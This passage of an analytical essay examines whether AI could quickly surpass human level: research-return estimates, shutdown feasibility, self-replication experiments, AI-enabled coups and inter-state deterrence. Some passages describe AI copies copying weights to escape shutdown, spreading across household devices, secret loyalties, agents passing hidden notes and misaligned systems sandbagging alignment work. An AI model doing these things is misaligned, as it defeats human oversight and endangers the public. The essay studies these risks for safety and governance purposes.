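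Finding flaws that appear in every copy at once is harder. Companies could help by publishing cheating rates for each type of situation instead of one average, with enough repeated runs to show whether failures are scattered or concentrated. Tests that change one thing for many copies at once, such as a news report or a message from an apparent colleague, would reveal some triggers. Testing cannot rule out a trigger that nobody has thought of. Researchers would have to find it by examining the weights, and they would need to examine only one copy because the weights are the same in all of them.

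## Whether ability would stop just above the human level

Amodei describes a country of geniuses in which each copy is somewhat better than a Nobel laureate. An obvious job for the copies is AI research. If they built something better than themselves, his description might be accurate for only a few months, and people would then have to control a system they had never tested. The description might stay accurate for years if the research ran into difficulties.

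### A workforce that improves itself

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Other technologies also help to improve themselves, since faster chips run better chip-design software, but people have always done much of the work in between. If AI did all of it, the loop could become far stronger. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code behind a model, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of construction and manufacturing.

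They express the loop in an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when labour is added. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the labour makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 0, a fixed amount of labour improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time the software becomes twice as good.

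Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A measures how efficiently a developer can run its models, doubling A doubles the number of copies that fit on the same chips. Research labour is then proportional to A, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(λ−β+1)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually combine the two exponents in one number, the returns to research effort:

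r = λ ÷ β

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is 1, and fades if r is below 1.

For their main calculation, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, successive doublings take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and nine of them take

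4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is a little more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The equation can't hold for much longer than that. It implies that infinitely many doublings would take only 18.75 months in total, so the software would become infinitely good less than two months after progress became ten times faster. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real limits rule this out, and that r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how much better AI could get before r fell that low.

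The value of λ, 1.40, is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes that λ is usually assumed to be at most 1. If λ were 1 and r were unchanged, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster instead of 17. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on λ.

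### How uncertain r is

Ho and Whitfill's figure for each subfield has a wide 90% credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. One interval runs from 1.069 to 3.212. The other two, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, extend well below 1, where progress would fade.

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, has made a newer estimate and collected several older ones (Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The older ones include one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

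| Basis of the estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

The best evidence for an explosion is that the only interval entirely above 1 is for language models, the kind of AI that matters most here. But the newest estimate, Tadepalli's, is barely above 1, and it uses a more relevant measure. Most of the others concern how much compute developers need to train a model, while Tadepalli's relies mainly on how much they need to run one, which determines how many AI researchers their chips can run.

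Tadepalli calculates r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research staff. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4. The logarithms of the unrounded factors are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives r = 1.07. This means that each time companies doubled their research staff, efficiency slightly more than doubled.

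The 0.92 is an average of widely differing estimates. Prices for running models that anyone can download suggest 1.17, which would make r about 1.4. Retraining older kinds of model with and without particular inventions suggests 0.09 for improvements that work at any scale, which would make r about 0.1.

Those experiments also suggest the main reason estimates of r may be too high. They accounted for a gain in efficiency of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023. Inventions that help mostly in large training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. Companies were increasing their computing power throughout this period, so these inventions kept becoming more useful. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed number of chips, much of that benefit might not recur.

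The value of r could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements from later stages of training and from better tools, both of which have contributed a lot to recent models. They may also undervalue gains in quality compared with gains in number. Other errors could go either way. For example, Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting people who publish papers in a field, so they miss anyone who works in secret or in a neighbouring field.

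### More copies or better ones

Even a large r wouldn't prove that AI would go far beyond the human level. Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. After nine doublings of efficiency, a developer could run 512 times as many AI geniuses on the same chips, but each might be no smarter than before. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

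If the gains are in training instead, they do produce better models. Nine doublings would let a developer train a model as though its cluster were 512 times larger. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each doubling of training adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Nine doublings would therefore add about 40 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would bring about two and a half times the improvement between those two models.

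Nobody knows where the best human experts would fall on this index, and progress might slow above their level. But a system that started slightly ahead of them and then gained 40 points would probably be more than slightly ahead. If the loop works at all for training, AI seems unlikely to stop at slightly better than the best person.

### What could hold the loop back

Estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder to find. For instance, AI researchers could gain a lot by removing duplicated text from their training data, but only once. The calculation of 17 months leaves out several other obstacles.

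A million AIs doing research might soon run short of chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that experiments already took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

A shortage would be less serious if careful thought could replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examined how four AI companies divided spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. If companies readily switch to computing when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, staff and computing can probably substitute for each other. In one version of the model, a 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices led companies to use about 2.6% more computing per employee, which suggests that substitution is easy. In that case, an intelligence explosion requires only that r be above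 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other version accounts for the best models getting larger, so that a realistic experiment needs more computing power each year. In this version the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, software alone could cause an explosion only if progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

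The pessimistic result is based on only 27 observations and assumes that research computing was always a third of training computing. If that ratio changed much over the decade, the result could be badly wrong. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, which favours the optimistic version. But inventions that work only at large scale are hard to test in small experiments, and they have produced most of the measured gains. Of all the obstacles, limited computing for experiments seems the most likely to stop an explosion that r would otherwise allow.

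**Data.** Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are, so AI might stall near the human level in particular. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this with reinforcement learning. That method also suits AI research, because a computer can measure whether a change makes training faster. It suits biology much less, because biological experiments are slow.

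AI might go far beyond people in some fields and stay near them in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. Narrow abilities might still be enough to threaten human control. An AI that was vastly better than anyone at finding flaws in software could defeat most of the technical barriers around it, even if it was no better at negotiation than a good diplomat.

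Tasks that resist automation could limit how much AI speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster. But Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed in July 2026 that progress could in principle keep accelerating if AI research improved both software and hardware and the remaining tasks were automated fast enough.

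Tadepalli turns this into a second condition for an explosion. AI has to become cheaper to run, because otherwise a fixed number of AI workers would have to cover more and more tasks. It also has to learn new tasks quickly enough that the work left to people doesn't hold up everything else. Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, and both returns have to be above 1. The return for learning new tasks is 3.45, well above 1, while the return for running costs is the 1.07 in the table. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat this as a probability, but the result does show that the published evidence leaves the question almost completely open.

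The figure of 3.45 relies on METR's time horizons. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. In the same data, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, AI would automate about 92% of the remaining work within a year. But the calculation assumes that an AI that can do one task of a given length can do every shorter one. Models can fail at short tasks that need judgement, so the last few per cent of the work could take much longer to automate than the calculation implies.

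Uneven progress could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. AI researchers might make many gains in program speed within a few months, because these are easy to test, and then slow down when only the harder problems remained. Such gains are also limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

**Training time.** The equation assumes that each improvement goes straight back into the workforce, but a leading training run can take three months or more. In the calculation above, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, so AI researchers would make discoveries faster than they could train new models to use them. If the workforce could improve only once every three months, and the other numbers stayed the same, the same software progress would take about 27 months instead of 17.

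Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that AI's ability can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up until generations were as short as developers could make them, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data might cause this long before AI reached any limit of intelligence itself.

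Developers can avoid part of the wait for training by improving existing models, and they can often cut running costs without any new training. Training time is therefore a reason to expect a slower intelligence explosion, but not to expect AI to stop at the human level.

### How much of AI research is already automatic

AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. On a more demanding measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, Anthropic says the figure rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To get these figures, the company divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. It hasn't published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't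 check them.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times as fast. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would reach 90% around September 2027, though the hardest tasks will probably come last.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Results depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that serves models to users. They also needed more help with longer tasks. Kahn reported in September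 that people had stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that this figure counts how long the agents ran, so it doesn't mean that each researcher had gained the equivalent of three colleagues. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, which would have increased its research activity anyway.

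None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff say Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% a point.

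The loop therefore doesn't yet seem strong enough to accelerate without more chips or more people. But these are averages over a period that began when AI barely helped, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones. AI may also be getting better at the judgement that people still provide. Anthropic compared AI's choices about the next step in a research project with its researchers' choices. Claude models from 2025 chose better half the time, and a model from April 2026 chose better 64% of the time.

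Forecasts differ widely. In an August 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20% that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. A November 2026 update to *AI 2027*, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), predicts much faster progress. It is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

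### How much time people would have

If r is below 1, progress could still jump when millions of AI researchers start work, because r determines only whether each round of progress is faster than the last. But after the jump, improvements would come more and more slowly. People might spend years with systems of similar ability, and a safeguard that worked on one version would have a fair chance of working on the next. This outcome best fits Amodei's picture of a country of geniuses that people learn to live with.

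AI progress would be much harder to manage at a faster pace, even if the pace then held steady. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress. OpenAI took about two months to close the channel through which its agents first left each other notes. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance by about 20 months' worth of progress in that time. The company might then have to fix the fault in a system far more capable than the one in which it began.

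If r is above 1, the time available to respond would also keep shrinking. A response that takes two months would be fast enough early in an explosion but far too slow a year later. Developers could use the first few months to build safeguards, but they might not realise that an explosion had begun, because its early part looks much like fast ordinary progress.

Long training runs would be of limited help. They would give people three months between one model and the next, but at ten times today's pace, each new model would be ahead of the last by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. People learn about dangerous systems partly by studying slightly weaker ones, and Ord warns that large jumps between models would take that opportunity away.

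A developer can always make more time by pausing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks over safety in the summer of 2026. But a pause would give up more progress as research sped up. At ten times today's pace, a company that paused for two weeks would lose what now takes almost five months to achieve. It would therefore have the strongest reason to keep going when a fault could do the most damage.

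Safety research would probably speed up as well. Chan and colleagues mention AI systems that, working on their own, found better solutions to one safety problem than human experts had. A developer could also move half its copies from making AI more capable to making it safer in an afternoon, which no company could do with human staff. But much of safety research lacks a quick test. A computer can easily measure whether a new algorithm halves the cost of training, but it's harder to measure whether a model would stay honest in a situation nobody has tested. If AI could do 90% of the work on ability but only half of the work on safety, ability research could become ten times faster and safety research only twice as fast.

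People would also have to trust the copies that did the work. A misaligned system could hold back its best ideas about alignment, or design a successor that shared its aims, and developers would have to catch this. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less AI research, they will lose some of the skill they need to find mistakes in it. They also note that recent models have become harder to oversee. Faster safety research would therefore help most if developers worked out how to check it before they handed it over to the copies.

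If r is close to 1, modest restraint might be enough to prevent an explosion. In Tadepalli's central case, an explosion becomes impossible if the returns to research on running costs fall by about 6%. No government could safely aim for exactly 6%, because the uncertainty is many times larger. But the result suggests that slowing progress might change its outcome as well as its timing.

### The measurements that would settle r

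The most valuable number to know is how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of AI performance is falling. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%. Companies could provide this number by reporting, every few months, how much computing they need to train a model to a fixed score and to run it at that score. They would have to report small and large models separately to show how much of the gain depends on having more chips.

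r also depends on the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how much they spend on human researchers, on computing for experiments and on running AI researchers. They found no public data on spending on AI researchers. With these figures, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort would give r directly, at least while progress was fairly steady.

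To find out whether experiments are the bottleneck, a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive with people but much cheaper with AI copies, because the company could vary their number from ten to ten thousand while keeping the chips for experiments fixed. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Ord would also measure the generation time for each of the main stages of training.

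Ord shows that even perfect measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because high returns may later fall and low returns may rise. Companies would therefore have to repeat the measurements and watch how r changed.

OpenAI has already begun something like the most useful experiment. It said in July that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the efficiency of its models improves no faster over the following year, either AI labour adds less than its quantity suggests or something else, probably the need to run experiments, is holding research back. If efficiency improves much faster and the company's growth in chips can't explain it, AI would probably stay near the human level only briefly.

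## Whether outsiders could stop the system or check its owner

Even an AI far smarter than any human would need computers to run on. The largest models need specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and network connections, and people operate all of these. An operator can stop every copy in a datacentre by cutting the power, however clever the copies are. This is the best reason to think that people could stop such a system. Outsiders could use the same method, since a government that didn't know what a developer's models were planning could still have the electricity company disconnect the building.

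Somebody has to decide to shut the system down in time, though. If ministers took two days to decide, a copy working around the clock at ten times human speed could do the equivalent of 60 eight-hour days of work to prepare. It could hide evidence, win over officials or copy its weights to other computers. Governments therefore need to settle beforehand who can order a shutdown, on what evidence, and who will carry it out. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work out such procedures with datacentre operators and AI companies, including ways to pause particular kinds of AI research.

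A pause limited to AI research would be much easier to order than a full shutdown. The copies that build better AI are the ones most likely to take a system beyond anyone's control, and a regulator could stop them without stopping the copies that a hospital might use to read scans. But the regulator would have to know which chips were doing which work, and the developer might by then rely on AI to assign the work. Chan and colleagues also suggest doing some automated research on networks with no outside connection, where it would be harder for copies to escape before the power went off.

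### What a shutdown would cost

If AI does a tenth of an organisation's work, the staff can cover for it by working about 11% more. If AI does nine tenths and the organisation has cut its staff to match, each remaining person would have to do ten people's work, and some of the people who knew how to do the AI's share would have left years ago. The disruption from a shutdown therefore rises much faster than the share of work that AI does.

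Officials will also want more evidence before ordering a more expensive shutdown. Suppose that losing control of a system would do $10 trillion of damage. A shutdown that costs $1 billion is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 0.01%. If it costs $1 trillion, the chance has to be above 10%. Early signs of trouble are usually ambiguous, so officials might act on a warning in the first year and ignore the same warning in the fifth. The AI wouldn't need to do anything to cause this, because its customers' reliance on it would make a shutdown more expensive.

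Governments can make a shutdown less disruptive if they start preparing early. They could require hospitals, banks and power companies to show that they can run for a few weeks on an older model or another company's model, and to hold drills for switching. An older model would be worse at the job but far better than nothing. It would also have different weights from its successor, though it might share some of the same flaws.

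### Copies outside the developer's computers

An off switch stops only the copies connected to it. A foreign government that stole a model's weights could run the model in its own datacentre. The developer couldn't shut down those copies, but the government could, because it would control the datacentre. People worry more about a model that copies its own weights to computers without their owners' knowledge.

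In early tests, AISI found that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat of self-replication, although they were improving rapidly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of relevant tasks. It could rent computers, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

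Palisade, an AI safety group in Berkeley, later tested stronger models, including GPT-5.4. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the group's director, Jeffrey Ladish, as warning that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" once it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, replied that the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that a company with even moderate monitoring would be a much harder target.

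Anthropic studied a different route, in which small models spread through cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). In a test of spreading from one device to the next, GLM-5.2, a far larger model whose weights anyone can download, reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

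The simulated devices in these tests had almost no protection, so Anthropic calls the results an upper bound on what would happen in practice. *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a ‘Digital Slime Mold’* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a test with two connected networks, the researchers broke in and set up the model themselves. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions the missing security steps. Marco Figueroa, who leads Mozilla's programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, accused Anthropic of "fear mongering driven marketing".

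Zhou and Freeman conclude, more cautiously, that models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the steps needed to spread by themselves, but make mistakes when they have to do them all in sequence. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 and may be able to spread by themselves soon afterwards. A population of them would grow slowly, doubling over a period of days, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Nobody has yet built such a system that works from start to finish.

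Such a population could do little at first, because the television boxes are slow. Together, 15 boxes produce 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, so they need 15 days to write the half million tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for one researcher-day. If the number of infected boxes doubled every three days, one box would become a million in two months. Those million boxes would write enough tokens each day for about 4,500 researchers, but with a model much weaker than the best. The network would need about 4.5 billion boxes to match the 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI can generate.

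A network like that could do serious damage, as ordinary malware does, and people might never get rid of it. But it would not be a country of geniuses, because a leading model is too big for such devices. An expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubts that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could currently replicate itself. Its weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and moving them across a monitored network would attract attention. If it did get out, it would need datacentre chips, whose owners pay for the electricity and can investigate what is using them.

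This protection will weaken as small models improve. In a few years, a household device may be able to run a model as capable as today's best. But by then defenders should have much better models and far more computing power. The risk is greatest if the defenders' best models can't be trusted either.

### Power without other people's help

A company that refused to switch off its copies would be harder to stop than any number of television boxes. It would own the building and employ good lawyers, and it might supply the government that wanted to stop it. This could happen without any fault in the AI, since the copies might be doing exactly what the company's chief executive asked.

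Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would remove an old limit on power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, and their refusal has stopped many illegal orders. If AI could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need to persuade them.

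The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. As a rough illustration, suppose each person has an independent 5% chance of doing so. If the plot needs 100 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it needs only ten, the chance is about 60%. If AI can do everything except give the orders, the person giving them doesn't need anyone else who might expose the plot.

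Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could be used like this. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without specifying what they should do if an order is illegal. An executive might have a model trained to be secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons. These methods can be combined. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI copies could tell them to build secret loyalty into the next model, which would pass it on to its successors. Years later, an army might buy a descendant of that model without detecting the loyalty.

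Better alignment wouldn't solve this problem, and in one respect it would make it worse, because a plotter needs an AI that reliably follows orders. Poor alignment would be dangerous too, because the plotters might win the coup and then lose control to the AI. In an online discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI with the weapons and would have few humans left to keep it in check.

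AI could also provide a check that human armies lack. If a developer trained a model to refuse to help with a coup, every copy would have that training, and a leader couldn't get round it by looking for more willing copies. Forethought recommends rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties and security that applies even to senior executives. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. But the people these rules are meant to restrain are the ones best placed to change a model's training, so outsiders would have to be able to inspect that training.

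Most of these dangers are some way off. Loyal robots can't seize a capital until an army has bought them, and the AI in these scenarios is much more capable than today's. The leaders of a company with no soldiers are also still easy to arrest. Exclusive access to advanced AI is the nearest danger, because it doesn't depend on a government adopting anything. But it gives a small group power over other people only if the group's AI is far better than theirs, which depends on how far the developer is ahead of its competitors.

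### How long a lead would last

The best public measure of how far outsiders lag compares closed models, which only their owners can run, with models whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it looked for the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best downloadable model. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

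Four months is probably too low an estimate of how far downloadable models trail closed ones. The gap rises to six months if a downloadable model has to outscore the older closed model instead of coming within the margin of error. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to go from the first to the second. Downloadable models also do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

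yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got a similar result to Epoch AI's from a different index. In June, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. A lag measured in this way shows how old a model the followers have caught up with, and they may need longer than that to catch up with the newest.

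None of these measures includes models that companies keep to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates and reports that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. The sources describe the strongest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, although none yet surpasses people in virtually every field. One piece of public evidence is that an unreleased version of Claude worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

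If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an equally good downloadable model appears four to eight months after the release, the company is seven to eleven months ahead of everyone who relies on downloadable models. That group includes most universities, newspapers and courts. The company's lead over its closest competitor could be much smaller, because the competitor has unreleased models too. The two companies might therefore be able to check each other even if no one else could.

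Mills reports that employees at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. This would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals but create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released. If a model is too dangerous to sell, a company could still give outside auditors, government scientists and perhaps a few competitors supervised access to it, so that somebody outside the company would know what it could do.

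### The same lead at two speeds

If one developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, the size of its lead depends on how fast AI is improving. The lead can be measured by how many months the same progress would take at today's pace.

If both keep going at that pace, the rival will stay four months behind. The leader would have better products and an advantage in some kinds of cyberattack, but it would have great trouble turning these into lasting power over anyone, because building factories, developing weapons and winning elections mostly take longer than four months. GPT-5.5 is clearly better than GPT-5, but nobody would expect a company with GPT-5.5 to overpower a world that had GPT-5.

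Now suppose that the leader's copies take over its research and make progress ten times faster. Over the next four months the leader gains 40 months of progress and the rival gains four, so the gap grows from four months to 40. The rival is now where the leader was when it sped up. The gap stops growing if the rival speeds up by the same amount, but keeps growing if it can't, perhaps because it has too few chips.

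| Case | Gap at the start | After four months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue at today's pace | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, and the rival does so four months later | 4 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| The leader speeds up tenfold, and the rival never does | 4 months | 40 months | 112 months |

In the second row, the rival is at most four months behind, but the gap in ability is ten times as large, equal to forty months of progress at the slower pace. The leader keeps that gap for as long as both continue at the faster pace. For comparison, the original ChatGPT was less than a month old forty months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

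A gradual acceleration leads to much the same result. On the path that takes about 17 months to reach ten times today's pace, a developer with a four-month lead starts with software less than twice as efficient as its rival's and ends with software more than 20 times as efficient. With the same number of chips, it could then run more than 20 copies of its AI for every copy its rival runs.

The leader might also use its advantage to stay ahead. Forethought mentions buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging them. A government that merged its country's AI projects into one could create a lead of many years. A lead could also shrink if employees change jobs, spies steal the model's weights, or a cautious leader stops to fix a safety problem. A theft could erase a 40-month lead in a day. That would help restore a balance of power, but the developer would be unable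 to switch off the stolen copies.

Even 40 months of extra AI progress would not give a leader a fleet of drones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep superhuman AI from speeding up technology much. But they warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cyberattacks need little new equipment, so a leader with vastly better AI could break into a great many computers within four months, including some that control weapons or power grids. Most other routes to power would require more time or a government's help.

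### Threats between states

A government can order a company in its own territory to stop, but it has no such authority over a company abroad or a foreign government that runs its own AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, say they think states would threaten sabotage instead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

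One argument that outsiders could stop the system starts with a state that rushes to build superintelligence. If the state loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others, for example by finding their nuclear submarines or building a defence against their missiles. Either way, its rivals have both a reason to stop it and the means. They could secretly sabotage its training runs, attack its computers over the internet or, in the extreme, bomb its datacentres. A state that expects such attacks has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme for similar reasons.

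Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, though they say keeping it stable could take care. They want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build datacentres far from cities, and to let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says such a regime may be the default if sabotage is easy enough, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how stable it would be.

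Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened. AI has no obvious equivalent. From outside, a training run that will produce a slightly better chatbot may look the same as one that will produce a decisive advantage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that the proposal works only if rivals can recognise dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

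Suppose an attack shuts down the leader's datacentres for two months. At today's pace, this cuts a four-month lead to two months. But if the leader is already 40 months ahead and its rival is still working at today's pace, the same attack cuts the lead only to 38 months. Sabotage is therefore most useful before the acceleration, when there is the least evidence that the acceleration will happen. A government that understood this might attack a project that was never going to accelerate, because by the time it could be sure, an attack would achieve very little.

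*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if states learn to protect their projects from hackers and spies, rivals can threaten them only with a missile attack, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Those defences would also make it harder for outsiders to stop an AI that had gone wrong inside a project. The paper does say mutual deterrence has one large advantage over a race, which is that both sides slow down.

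Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, threats of sabotage will persist even if they are a risky basis for peace, and governments should work on making them less likely to start a war. Delaney reviews the dispute in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and includes both the chips and the power supply among the possible targets. An AI's physical dependence on both lets a government switch it off at home and would also let a foreign government switch it off from abroad.

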